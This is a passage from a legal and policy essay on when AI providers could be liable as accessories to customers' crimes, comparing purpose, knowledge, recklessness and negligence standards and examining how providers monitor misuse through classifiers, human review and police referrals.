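The American military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. It is not publicly known whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or what officers checked before firing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and had stressed that a human makes the final decision.

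Amodei's ignorance is believable, since undisputed evidence shows that Anthropic cannot see military prompts, and it would be a good defense against a charge of complicity in this strike. The fact that a human made the decision is a much weaker defense, because an accessory's help always reaches the victim through someone else's decision, as Tesch's gas did through the decisions of the SS men who used it.

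A prosecutor would also have to identify a crime by the principal. If the officers believed the school was a military building, they may have breached their duty to verify the target, but they did not commit the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. A claim that the software was unreliable, or that its makers oversold it, would be about the makers' own carelessness. Publishing the review could still matter for later strikes. If the review described a fault in the AI and the supplier didn't fix it, the supplier would know about a danger to civilians, though not about a plan to kill them.

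### Causing, contributing and being linked

The *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding. Unlike the law of complicity, they classify a company by its connection with the harm, and the closer the connection, the more the company should do.

| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A provider publishes its users' private conversations | Stop, and help repair the harm |
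| It contributes to the harm | A provider adapts a model so that the police ministry can find believers | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help repair it |
| Its product is directly linked to the harm through a customer, but it has not contributed | The ministry uses an ordinary translation tool on believers' letters, despite the provider's reasonable precautions | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

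A company's product can be linked to harm that nobody at the company knows about, so the Principles say every company should look for possible harms without waiting for proof that it knew of them or intended them. They call this human rights due diligence and say companies should do more of it in war zones. A supplier that cannot see its customer's prompts can still study the customer's record, ask about the intended use and follow up credible reports. Under the Principles, Microsoft should have investigated each service named in the December letter, even if the letter did not prove what the company knew or intended.

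Knowledge still matters in deciding whether a company contributes to abuses or is only linked to them. In a 2017 paper about banks, the UN human rights office advised that a bank linked to a client's abuses can come to contribute to them if it knows or should know about the harm and does not take reasonable steps. The Principles also do not replace the legal test for complicity, which their commentary describes much as the judges in *Furundžija* did.

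A provider can most easily use its influence over a customer, which the Principles call leverage, before it signs a contract. Anthropic used its leverage by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and lost the customer. If the reports about the Nimbus contract are right, Google and Amazon gave up much of theirs. IHRB judged Microsoft's eventual response closer to the Principles than Palantir's defence of its military work, but noted that Microsoft had acted because of journalists and lawyers, not its employees' protests.

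Being linked to harm is far too broad a basis for punishment, because it covers a great many companies. It is a more reasonable basis for an inquiry, which is the first thing it requires. Enforcing that requirement is difficult. France's 2017 law on corporate vigilance made part of the Principles compulsory, but only for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so an AI provider with a few hundred staff could supply an army without being covered.

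## What a provider would have to monitor under each standard

France's vigilance law requires large companies to look for possible harm. The law of complicity does not, but some of its standards give a cautious provider strong reasons to monitor its customers, while others give it almost none.

| Standard | What a cautious provider would do | The fraud ring's account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Search for nothing, but stop its own staff from encouraging crime or tailoring help for it | It could leave the account open even after the analyst's report |
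| Specific knowledge | Read the complaints and flags that reach it, and stop helping once it knows of a crime | It closes the account when the analyst recognises the fake bank messages |
| Knowledge, including wilful blindness | Also follow up strong suspicions about particular customers | It examines the account after a bank's credible complaint |
| Recklessness | Also screen all customers for serious risks it is aware of | It runs a fraud classifier on everyone, because it knows that fraudsters use the model |
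| Negligence | Also screen for risks that a reasonable provider would be aware of | It checks for fraud as thoroughly as a reasonable provider would |

Under a purpose standard, the provider mainly needs to monitor its own employees. If a salesman coached a customer on impersonating banks, that could be the evidence of purpose that was missing in *Talisman*. The provider could read every customer's conversations without wanting any of the crimes to happen.

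Under a specific-knowledge standard, a provider must respond to evidence of wrongdoing that reaches it but, again, does not have to search for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and it disrupted the operation. If it had confirmed the lead and left the accounts open, a court applying a knowledge standard could have treated it as an accessory from then on. A provider under this standard needs staff who read complaints and have the authority to close accounts.

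A recklessness standard requires much more monitoring, because a provider can be aware of a serious risk without knowing which customers create it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on criminals who misuse their models, so none could deny knowing the general risk. A court would have to decide whether the company was justified in taking that risk, which depends largely on how well it screened. The Passau study of German law similarly found that up-to-date safeguards usually protect a provider.

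Negligence adds an outside measure of how much screening is enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, the judge in *Peoni*, held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the trade did without radios, but Hand thought a whole industry could be careless. By that reasoning, an AI provider could not defend weak screening merely by showing that its competitors' screening was just as weak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand proposed that a precaution is necessary if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size.

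### The tools

A provider can check a customer's identity before it answers any requests. Anthropic has begun asking some users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a narrower check at OpenAI, where adults whom the company's software has mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside firm, Persona. A verified name helps a provider recognise a banned customer who comes back, but the provider learns little from it about what the customer is doing. The user may also be someone other than the account holder. Security Affairs' *Google* reports a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software.

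Automated classifiers are models that examine the content itself and score how likely a message or picture is to belong to a category such as fraud. The company chooses the score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more crime but also flags more innocent people. OpenAI (2025) says its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that it also uses a child-abuse classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Google combines classifiers with protections inside its Gemini models, and disables malicious accounts.

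A provider mostly finds the kinds of misuse it searches for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were once looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. Similarly, a provider with a good classifier for fraud but none for violence would learn a lot about a fraud ring but nothing about a man planning an attack.

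Some misuse is visible only when an account's requests are read together. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users invented personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The users asked ChatGPT to do ordinary office tasks, such as extracting usernames, removing hyperlinks and formatting data for worksheets. But they also asked it to polish work reports that revealed how they kept the operation secret. A reviewer who read all these requests would see what the worksheets were for, which a classifier that scored each request separately might miss.

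Outside information also helps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the starting points for the company's investigations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies, so it sees some of the damage that cannot be seen in a chatbot's logs.

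Anthropic built another tool, Clio, to find patterns without having staff read individual conversations. The company explained in December 2024 that a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and gives the rest titles that employees can browse. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam and discover that its classifiers sometimes flagged questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Browsing such groups gives a company general knowledge. If its safety staff then trace a suspicious group to particular accounts, they begin to acquire specific knowledge.

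Human reviewers make the most serious decisions. At OpenAI, they have only limited access to flagged conversations and work under confidentiality rules. OpenAI says that when they find a serious violation, it tries to close the user's other accounts too, and the user can appeal. Reviewers who have read the same case can still disagree about it. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised.

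### What the companies report

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. These totals include accounts banned for reasons other than crime, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. When Anthropic studied how hackers had used its models over the year to March 2026, it analysed 832 banned accounts, the ones with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A provider's contract lets it ban a customer on much weaker evidence than a court would need to find that the provider knew of a crime.

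OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. The rise may partly reflect better detection. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or image, so the total overstates the number of offenders caught.

The misuse reports describe selected cases. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, hacking and surveillance. Such reports are good evidence that a company can find organised abuse and knows it exists, but they cannot show what share of it the company finds, because nobody has counted the cases it missed.

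OpenAI also referred users to the police or other authorities more than 200 times between July and September 2026. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

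### An invented week of conversations

A flag is usually weak evidence that a conversation is criminal. Suppose a provider handles one billion conversations a week and one in 100,000, or 10,000 in total, is criminal. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, which gives 9,500 true flags and about one million false ones. A second check, whose mistakes are independent of the first, keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 8,550 true flags and about 10,000 false ones.

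| Stage | Criminal conversations | Lawful conversations | Share that is criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | About 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | 8,550 | About 10,000 | 46% |

The classifier correctly clears 99.9 per cent of lawful conversations, yet more than 99 per cent of its flags are wrong, because lawful conversations are so much more common. Before any check, the odds that a conversation is criminal are 1 to 99,999. The classifier is 950 times as likely to flag a criminal conversation as a lawful one (0.95 ÷ 0.001), so a flag raises the odds to about 0.0095 to 1. The second check is 90 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one (0.90 ÷ 0.01), so if it keeps the flag, the odds rise to about 0.86 to 1, a 46 per cent probability that the conversation is criminal.

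The improvement depends on the second check being independent of the first. If it is another model that reads the same text, both may misclassify a realistic thriller as a plan. If the second check kept 10 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, about 100,000 false flags would remain, and only 8 per cent of all remaining flags would be right. A complaint from a victim or a payment in a stolen name is more useful, because whatever made the classifier mistake fiction for a plan is unlikely to have produced those too.

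The second check also determines whether human review is feasible. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take about 4,200 full-time reviewers, compared with about 77 for the flags that survive the second check.

If each review costs $10, the provider spends about $1,060 for every crime it finds by reviewing all the classifier's flags, and about $22 by reviewing only the flags that survive. Under Hand's negligence formula, if the crimes are frauds and each discovery prevents a $300 loss, a reasonable provider would review only the surviving flags. If the crimes were planned killings, reviewing all the flags would be worth the money, so negligence law could require very different amounts of reading for different crimes. But counting only the provider's expenses would leave out the fact that reviewing all the flags means strangers read about a million lawful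 conversations every week.

### When a flag becomes knowledge

A flag that is right less than 1 per cent of the time does not give anyone knowledge of a crime. Even the flags that remain after the second check are more likely wrong than right, so they do not support the belief that a crime is probable, which New York's facilitation offence requires. To be 95 per cent sure that one of these remaining flags is right, a reviewer would need further evidence about 22 times as likely to turn up in a criminal case as in an innocent one. She may find it within a minute if, for example, the user has pasted in other people's card numbers and asked for a program to test which still work, or she may read for an hour and still be unsure whether the user is writing a novel.

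Hash matches are much stronger evidence. They produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026, while a classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018. American judges disagree about whether a match is equivalent to a person viewing the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and an officer without a warrant opened the files, which nobody at Google had viewed. The Ninth Circuit held that he needed a warrant because he learned more from the files than Google had told him. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit had allowed a similar search because the match made it virtually certain what the files showed.

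Those cases concern police searches rather than complicity, but the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would help a plaintiff argue that a company knew about an image that only its software had checked. It would not help if the software were an ordinary classifier, because a classifier's results are not close to virtually certain. Even if a match were certain, no person would have chosen to keep helping the user.

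A backlog of unread flags is a harder case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. In the invented example, a manager who leaves the 18,550 surviving flags unread knows that about 8,550 are right, but not which ones. Her knowledge is still only general, but nearly half of the flagged conversations are criminal, and 77 people could review them all in a week. A court that required specific knowledge should still rule for the company unless she left the flags unread because of what she would find in them. Under a recklessness or negligence standard, the company could lose because of the same backlog.

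### Where monitoring fails

All these tools depend on access to what customers type. If a contract forbids the provider from keeping content, a classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but a reviewer who receives the flag later has nothing to read. The Tumbler Ridge attacker described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. A system that didn't keep each day's messages might have missed the pattern unless it had something like OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing.

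Customers who run a model on their own servers can keep everything from the provider, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The provider can still search its own emails and invoices, as Microsoft did over Unit 8200. For the police ministry's system, those records may be enough because they include the specification.

A publisher of downloadable weights has no conversations to classify. A recklessness or negligence standard would therefore apply mainly to the publisher's decisions before release, such as how it tested the model and whether it released the weights at all. After release, the publisher can do little more than read reports of misuse and ask websites to take down versions built for crime.

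Banned users can also return by opening new accounts. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI's system for catching such users had missed the attacker's second account, and promised to strengthen it. Integrators create a similar gap, because the provider may not know who their users are. None of these gaps by itself makes the provider liable under a knowledge standard, but under a negligence standard a plaintiff could argue that the provider should not have sold the service in a form it could not monitor.

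### Banks, abuse images and online hosts

Banks work under something close to a negligence standard. An American bank must collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and take reasonable steps to verify them. It must also report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Banks use software to monitor all their customers' payments, because waiting for complaints would not meet the "reason to suspect" test. Federal law protects a bank from civil suits over its reports and forbids it to tell the customer about them.

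As a result, American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks whose systems had produced about 16 million alerts and 640,000 such reports in a year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. The trade group has an interest in making the system look wasteful, and a report can be useful years later even if investigators never contact the bank about it. Still, the figures resemble those in the invented example, with many alerts for each one that matters.

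Bank rules also separate monitoring from complicity. A bank that carelessly fails to file a report can be punished for that failure without being guilty of its customer's crime. British law also protects a bank that reports. If the bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. If the agency agrees, or does not refuse within seven working days, the bank does not commit money laundering by making the payment. An AI provider has no comparable procedure. If it reported the fraud ring and the police asked it to leave the account open while they investigated, it would have to rely on a judge not to hold it responsible for doing so.

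Under American law, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving child abuse images must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. The statute says that it does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such images. One advantage of this limit is that it helps avoid a constitutional problem. If the government ordered the searches, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence it had found without a warrant. OpenAI and Anthropic search anyway, and then have to report what they find.

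The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a similar combination for companies that host what users post. Under Article 8, no authority may impose a general duty to monitor that content or to look for illegal activity. Article 6 protects a host from liability for a user's illegal content unless the host has actual knowledge of it. In a suit for damages, the host also loses the protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it must quickly remove it or block access to keep the protection.

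Under Article 16 of the Act, a complaint counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A complaint with a picture of child abuse would pass that test, but one saying that a customer "seems to be a fraudster" would not. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection merely because it searched for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Complicity law has no such rule, and a similar one for AI providers would let them run classifiers without fearing that the search itself would count against them.

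It is less clear how much of an AI company's business the Act covers. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers only ChatGPT Search, and Anthropic also reports on only some features of Claude. Article 6 protects hosts from liability for information that a user provided. That would include a list of victims uploaded by a fraudster, but probably not a message the model writes to them. The ban on general monitoring applies to the same kinds of service, so possibly neither the protection nor the ban applies to text that a provider's model writes.

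### Identity checks for cloud customers

The United States came close to requiring companies that rent out computing power to check their foreign customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules under which American cloud companies would verify who these customers were. He was responding to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and disappeared before investigators could identify them. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

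In January 2024 the department published a draft rule that would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Industry groups objected to the expense and warned that foreign customers would move to competitors elsewhere. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Trump's own 2021 order, the legal basis for the identity checks, remained in force.

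Even if the rule had been finished, it would have done little about the fraud ring. It covered foreign customers and would have required cloud companies to record who rented computing power, not what a chatbot wrote for customers. It would have been more useful against someone who downloaded a model's weights and rented servers to run them, because the cloud company might then be the only business able to identify that person.

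### Privacy and mistaken reports

Screening affects everyone who uses the service, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Safety reviewers see the same sort of material. Clio and similar tools reduce how much employees read, but a model still has to process every conversation it summarises.

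*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that American and Canadian law allow, but do not require, a company to give the authorities a user's details in an emergency. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to tell the authorities promptly once it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Since suspicion is enough, a European host may have to report a user long before it knows enough to be an accessory to the user's crime.

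OpenAI reported a 25-year-old former bank analyst in Florida to police after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Police then spoke to the woman, whose screenshots of his many threatening messages confirmed the threat independently of the chat logs. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and the court gave him eight years of probation without a prison term.

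It is less certain that a referral in Brazil prevented harm. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who seemed to be planning to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information on. Police arrested him in June and found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at his home, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). He spent 54 days in custody. By September prosecutors had not charged him, and his lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the farmer was serious, but if he was not, it led to his detention over a plan he did not have.

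In both cases the police received what the user had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies can change the meaning of a message, for example by showing that the user was answering a question or continuing a story. A company that reports a user should send both sides of the conversation, especially because its model's replies may have contributed to the problem.

Human review reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's classifier flagged the picture, a reviewer looked at it, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Anthropic granted 42,000 of 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, or about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the previous six months. Successful appeals amounted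 to 0.4 per cent of all bans, but many people who are wrongly banned may never appeal.

The police have also arrested a Florida woman whom Anthropic reported after she told Claude about her violent ideas, and she faces a felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). OpenAI has loosened its criteria so that it can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. The new criteria would have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but they will also cover more people who would never have hurt anyone. Until the companies publish the outcomes of their referrals, outsiders cannot tell how many users of each kind the companies are reporting.

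## The arguments for each standard and for combining them

Mistaken bans and police reports are a reason to prefer a purpose standard. If a provider is liable only when it wants a crime to succeed, complicity law gives it no reason to act on a weak suspicion. But the law also gives it no reason to act when it is certain that a customer is using its service to commit a crime. Whether that is worse than the mistaken bans and reports depends partly on why helping a wrongdoer is blameworthy.

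### What makes help blameworthy

Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, explained in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) why the law needs a separate idea of complicity. Someone who hands matches to an arsonist does not cause the fire in the sense that someone who leaves a candle burning under a curtain does, because people ordinarily regard the arsonist's free choice as the cause. The law therefore holds the helper responsible for the arsonist's crime without treating the help as its cause. This account fits a purpose standard well, since a helper who wants the crime has joined in the arsonist's choice. It does not rule out a lower standard, and in *Reckless Complicity* (1997) Kadish considered extending liability to some helpers who are only reckless.

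The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part makes a difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrews took part that no single crew's bombs mattered much to the firestorm, but each airman intended to do his share of the raid, even if he hated it. By this reasoning, the engineers who build the police ministry's system take part in the persecution even if they think the ban is wrong. A merchant who knows about a crime but intends only to make a sale is not clearly doing a share of it, so Kutz's account is closer to the purpose standard.

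Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think that knowingly contributing is enough. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they express the blame for helping roughly as

(R × B × C) + (R × S)

where R is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on whether he acted voluntarily and what he knew, B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the help contributed, and S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the structure matters. If the helper had no way of knowing what he was helping with, R is zero and so is the blame. If he knew and was indifferent, S is zero but the first part remains, and it grows with the gravity of the wrong. Wanting the wrong adds to the blame without being necessary for it.

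Lepora and Goodin also think that knowingly helping wrongdoers can be the right choice overall. In 1994 aid workers fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps in Zaire, where the people who had carried out the genocide were in control and regrouping. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in protest, while other sections stayed to treat the sick. A knowledge standard in criminal law would need a defence for those who stayed, such as the English defence of acting reasonably.

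### "Someone else would have supplied it"

After the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Many suppliers similarly argue that their help was available elsewhere, but this is not a complete excuse under any of the three accounts. Kadish requires only that the help could have contributed to the crime. Lepora and Goodin ask whether it could have been essential in some way events might have unfolded, and Kutz considers the difference it made irrelevant. If the excuse worked, each of ten willing suppliers could point to the other nine, and none of them would be responsible.

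The excuse can still reduce the blame. A model that repeats information available in any library contributes less than one that writes a persuasive message to a particular victim, so C is smaller in the first case.

Replaceability matters more to whether liability would do any good. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman argued that making third parties liable for failing to stop a wrongdoer is worthwhile only if, among other things, they can reliably stop him whatever alternatives he has. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings off Microsoft's cloud within days. A fraud ring that loses its account can download an open-weight model, though its scam messages may be worse and it will have to run the model itself. Punishing a provider that knowingly served the ring could therefore be fair but prevent little fraud.

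### The case for purpose

One argument against a knowledge standard is that sellers should not have to investigate their customers. Learned Hand's court had this concern about dealers in sugar and yeast, and it applies more strongly to an API seller, which has far more customers and knows less about each. One reply is that a specific-knowledge standard does not require a company to investigate anyone.

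That reply is right about the rule but may be too optimistic about how companies would respond. Suppose an account earns a provider $200 a year, and the provider sees a 1 per cent chance that a jury would later decide it had known of a fraud and award $50,000. The expected cost is $500, so the provider does better to close the account, even though the customer is very probably innocent. The provider would have to pay the whole award if it wrongly trusted the customer, but most of the harm from wrongly closing the account would fall on the customer. A purpose standard largely removes this problem, because a jury is much less likely to conclude wrongly that a provider making an ordinary sale wanted someone to be defrauded.

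Defenders of the purpose standard also argue that punishment should match a person's commitment to the wrong. Under a knowledge standard, a shopkeeper who knowingly sold a gun for a murder would be guilty of murder. Many people would think that too harsh, even if they wanted him punished. But this objection is as much to the label and the sentence as to the standard. German law requires a lower sentence for an accessory than for the principal, and New York has a lesser offence of criminal facilitation. The argument is weaker in a civil suit, because a person ordered to pay damages is not labelled a murderer.

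The remaining argument is that lawful users keep their access and privacy when providers don't have to fear liability for their customers' crimes. Monitoring does burden lawful users, but the choice of standard may affect how much providers monitor less than this argument assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic already screen conversations and ban accounts, even though they are American companies and federal criminal law usually requires purpose. They have other reasons to do so, including their reputations, civil suits and the duty to report abuse images, so a purpose standard would not make them stop.

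### The case for knowledge

A company seldom wants its customers to commit crimes; it wants their money. Critics of the purpose standard think this should not excuse it, because a firm that profits from a massacre without caring about it hardly deserves better treatment than one that hates the victims. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the indifferent firm deserves somewhat better treatment, but not an acquittal. The purpose standard does not excuse every such firm, because work tailored to the customer can prove purpose. The two standards differ mainly over a company that knowingly keeps selling an unchanged product, which the purpose standard protects.

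Purpose is also hard to prove against a company whose decisions pass through many employees. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). He was discussing agents that break into systems by themselves, but the difficulty is similar when the criminal is a customer. Prosecutors can partly overcome it with circumstantial evidence, such as an inflated price. If no such evidence exists, the company most likely had no such purpose, and the argument about proof becomes the earlier argument about indifference. Knowledge can also be hard to prove, as the German prosecutors of the CyberBunker's operators found.

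Victims' need for compensation is a more practical reason to hold helpers liable. Congress first gave victims of terrorism a right to sue after hijackers murdered an American passenger on the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, and successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Mentzer explains in *Reading Minds* that these victims often sue companies instead of terrorists because the attackers may have died in the attack, live beyond the reach of American courts, or have no money. People who lose their savings to a fraud ring have the same trouble collecting from the people who cheated them.

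Her loss justifies compensating her, but it is not evidence that the provider was an accomplice. A compensation fund, compulsory insurance or a negligence claim might help her more, because each could cover frauds that no employee knew about. Treble damages also make mistakes expensive for businesses whose customers have both lawful and unlawful activities. Mentzer gives the example of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, which sponsors armed groups but also controls firms that built a railway, a dam and a gas pipeline.

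### Whether a knowledge standard rewards not looking

American courts faced this problem in the early days of the internet. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe was not responsible for defamation in a newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a state judge in New York treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive language. This left the more careful company in a worse legal position. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

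An example with invented numbers shows when the same problem would arise for an AI provider. Suppose monitoring would cost the provider $20 million a year, and dropping the bad customers it found would cost another $5 million in lost profit. The provider would pay $200 million if a court held it liable for helping them. Assume that a provider that monitors its customers and acts on what it finds is safe from liability, and that one that does not monitor them has a probability *p* of being liable for wilful blindness.

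Looking and acting costs $25 million, while not looking has an expected cost of *p* × $200 million. Looking is therefore cheaper only if *p* is more than 12.5 per cent (25/200). The table uses a *p* of 10 per cent where wilful blindness counts.

| Rule | Looks and drops bad customers | Looks and keeps them | Does not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | $25 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Actual knowledge only | $25 million | $220 million | $0 |
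| Knowledge, including wilful blindness | $25 million | $220 million | $20 million |
| The same, with a duty to inquire | $25 million | $220 million | $40 million |

The company's cheapest choice under each of the first three rules is not to look for bad customers, so a purpose standard has the same weakness. If the company looks anyway, perhaps to protect its reputation, it saves $5 million under a purpose standard by keeping the bad customers, while under a knowledge standard it would be reckless to keep them. A knowledge standard makes companies act on the information they have, but it can also give them a reason to collect less.

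The doctrine of wilful blindness is unlikely to solve this by itself. A provider that never hired investigators and suspects no particular customer would not meet the *Global-Tech* test, so its *p* is probably well below 12.5 per cent.

A duty to inquire directly penalizes a company for failing to monitor. In the last row, a regulator has a 50% chance of catching such a company and imposing an additional $40 million fine. This adds $20 million to the expected cost of not monitoring, which makes monitoring cheaper by $15 million.

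Protection for good-faith monitoring works by making it safer to look. Suppose a company that looks and acts still faces a 5 per cent chance that a jury would treat its own records as proof that it knew about customers it missed. The expected cost of looking is then $35 million, and the threshold for *p* rises to 17.5 per cent. If *p* is 15 per cent, not looking is cheaper, at $30 million. A rule that monitoring records cannot by themselves prove knowledge of unidentified crimes would bring the cost of looking back to $25 million, and the company would monitor. If *p* were only 10 per cent, the protection would not be enough, and the company would monitor only if it had a duty to. The protection should not cover a manager who finds the ring and keeps its account open.

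The size of the company matters too. A start-up with a tenth of the customers might face a tenth of the liability, $20 million, and lose only $500,000 by dropping bad accounts. But if much of the cost of monitoring is fixed, the start-up might still spend $15 million on it. Monitoring would then save it money only if *p* were above 77.5 per cent. A duty that made sense for the large provider could drive the small one out of business. Even for the large provider, a duty that costs $25 million a year would be wasteful if it prevented only $10 million of fraud. These figures also leave out what users lose when somebody reads their conversations.

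### Mixed rules

Because each standard suits some cases badly, several writers and judges have combined them. One combination requires only knowledge for grave wrongs and purpose for lesser ones, as Justice Fleming suggested in *Lauria*. Lepora and Goodin's formula supports this, because it multiplies the blame for indifferent help by the badness of the wrong. The combination would also leave most trade unaffected, since few customers are planning grave wrongs. But it seems odd to require less fault for the crimes that carry the heaviest sentences. The Rome Statute does roughly the opposite, since it uses the word "purpose" for crimes against humanity.

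A lesser offence for someone who knowingly helps, with a penalty that rises with the gravity of the crime, answers most of this objection. The line between grave and lesser crimes would still be hard to apply to fraud, because the analyst who recognises the ring's first fake bank message cannot tell whether the ring will steal $50 or hundreds of people's savings. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by listing the crimes that count as grave.

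Another combination requires knowledge for tailored help and purpose for generic services. A supplier that adapts its product has usually learned what the customer wants, so the rule would not force it to investigate. The rule would hold the ministry's supplier responsible but not ordinary API sellers. Its main defect is that it would protect the manager who reads the report on the fraud ring and keeps the account open for the revenue. It might also encourage companies to have customers tailor the model themselves with automated tools, so that no engineer learns what it is for.

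Lower courts could read *Taamneh* as requiring pure knowledge, true purpose or an intent to facilitate the wrong. For terrorism suits, Mentzer proposes a more flexible standard that puts the mental state and the amount of help on a sliding scale, so that weak evidence of one would require strong evidence of the other. A company that tailored its help could be liable if it knew of the wrong, while a company that sold an ordinary service would usually be liable only if its mental state was closer to purpose. This standard fits the Supreme Court's reasoning and avoids a sharp line between tailored and generic help. However, it gives a compliance officer little guidance on whether to close an account today, and an uncertain officer will tend to close it.

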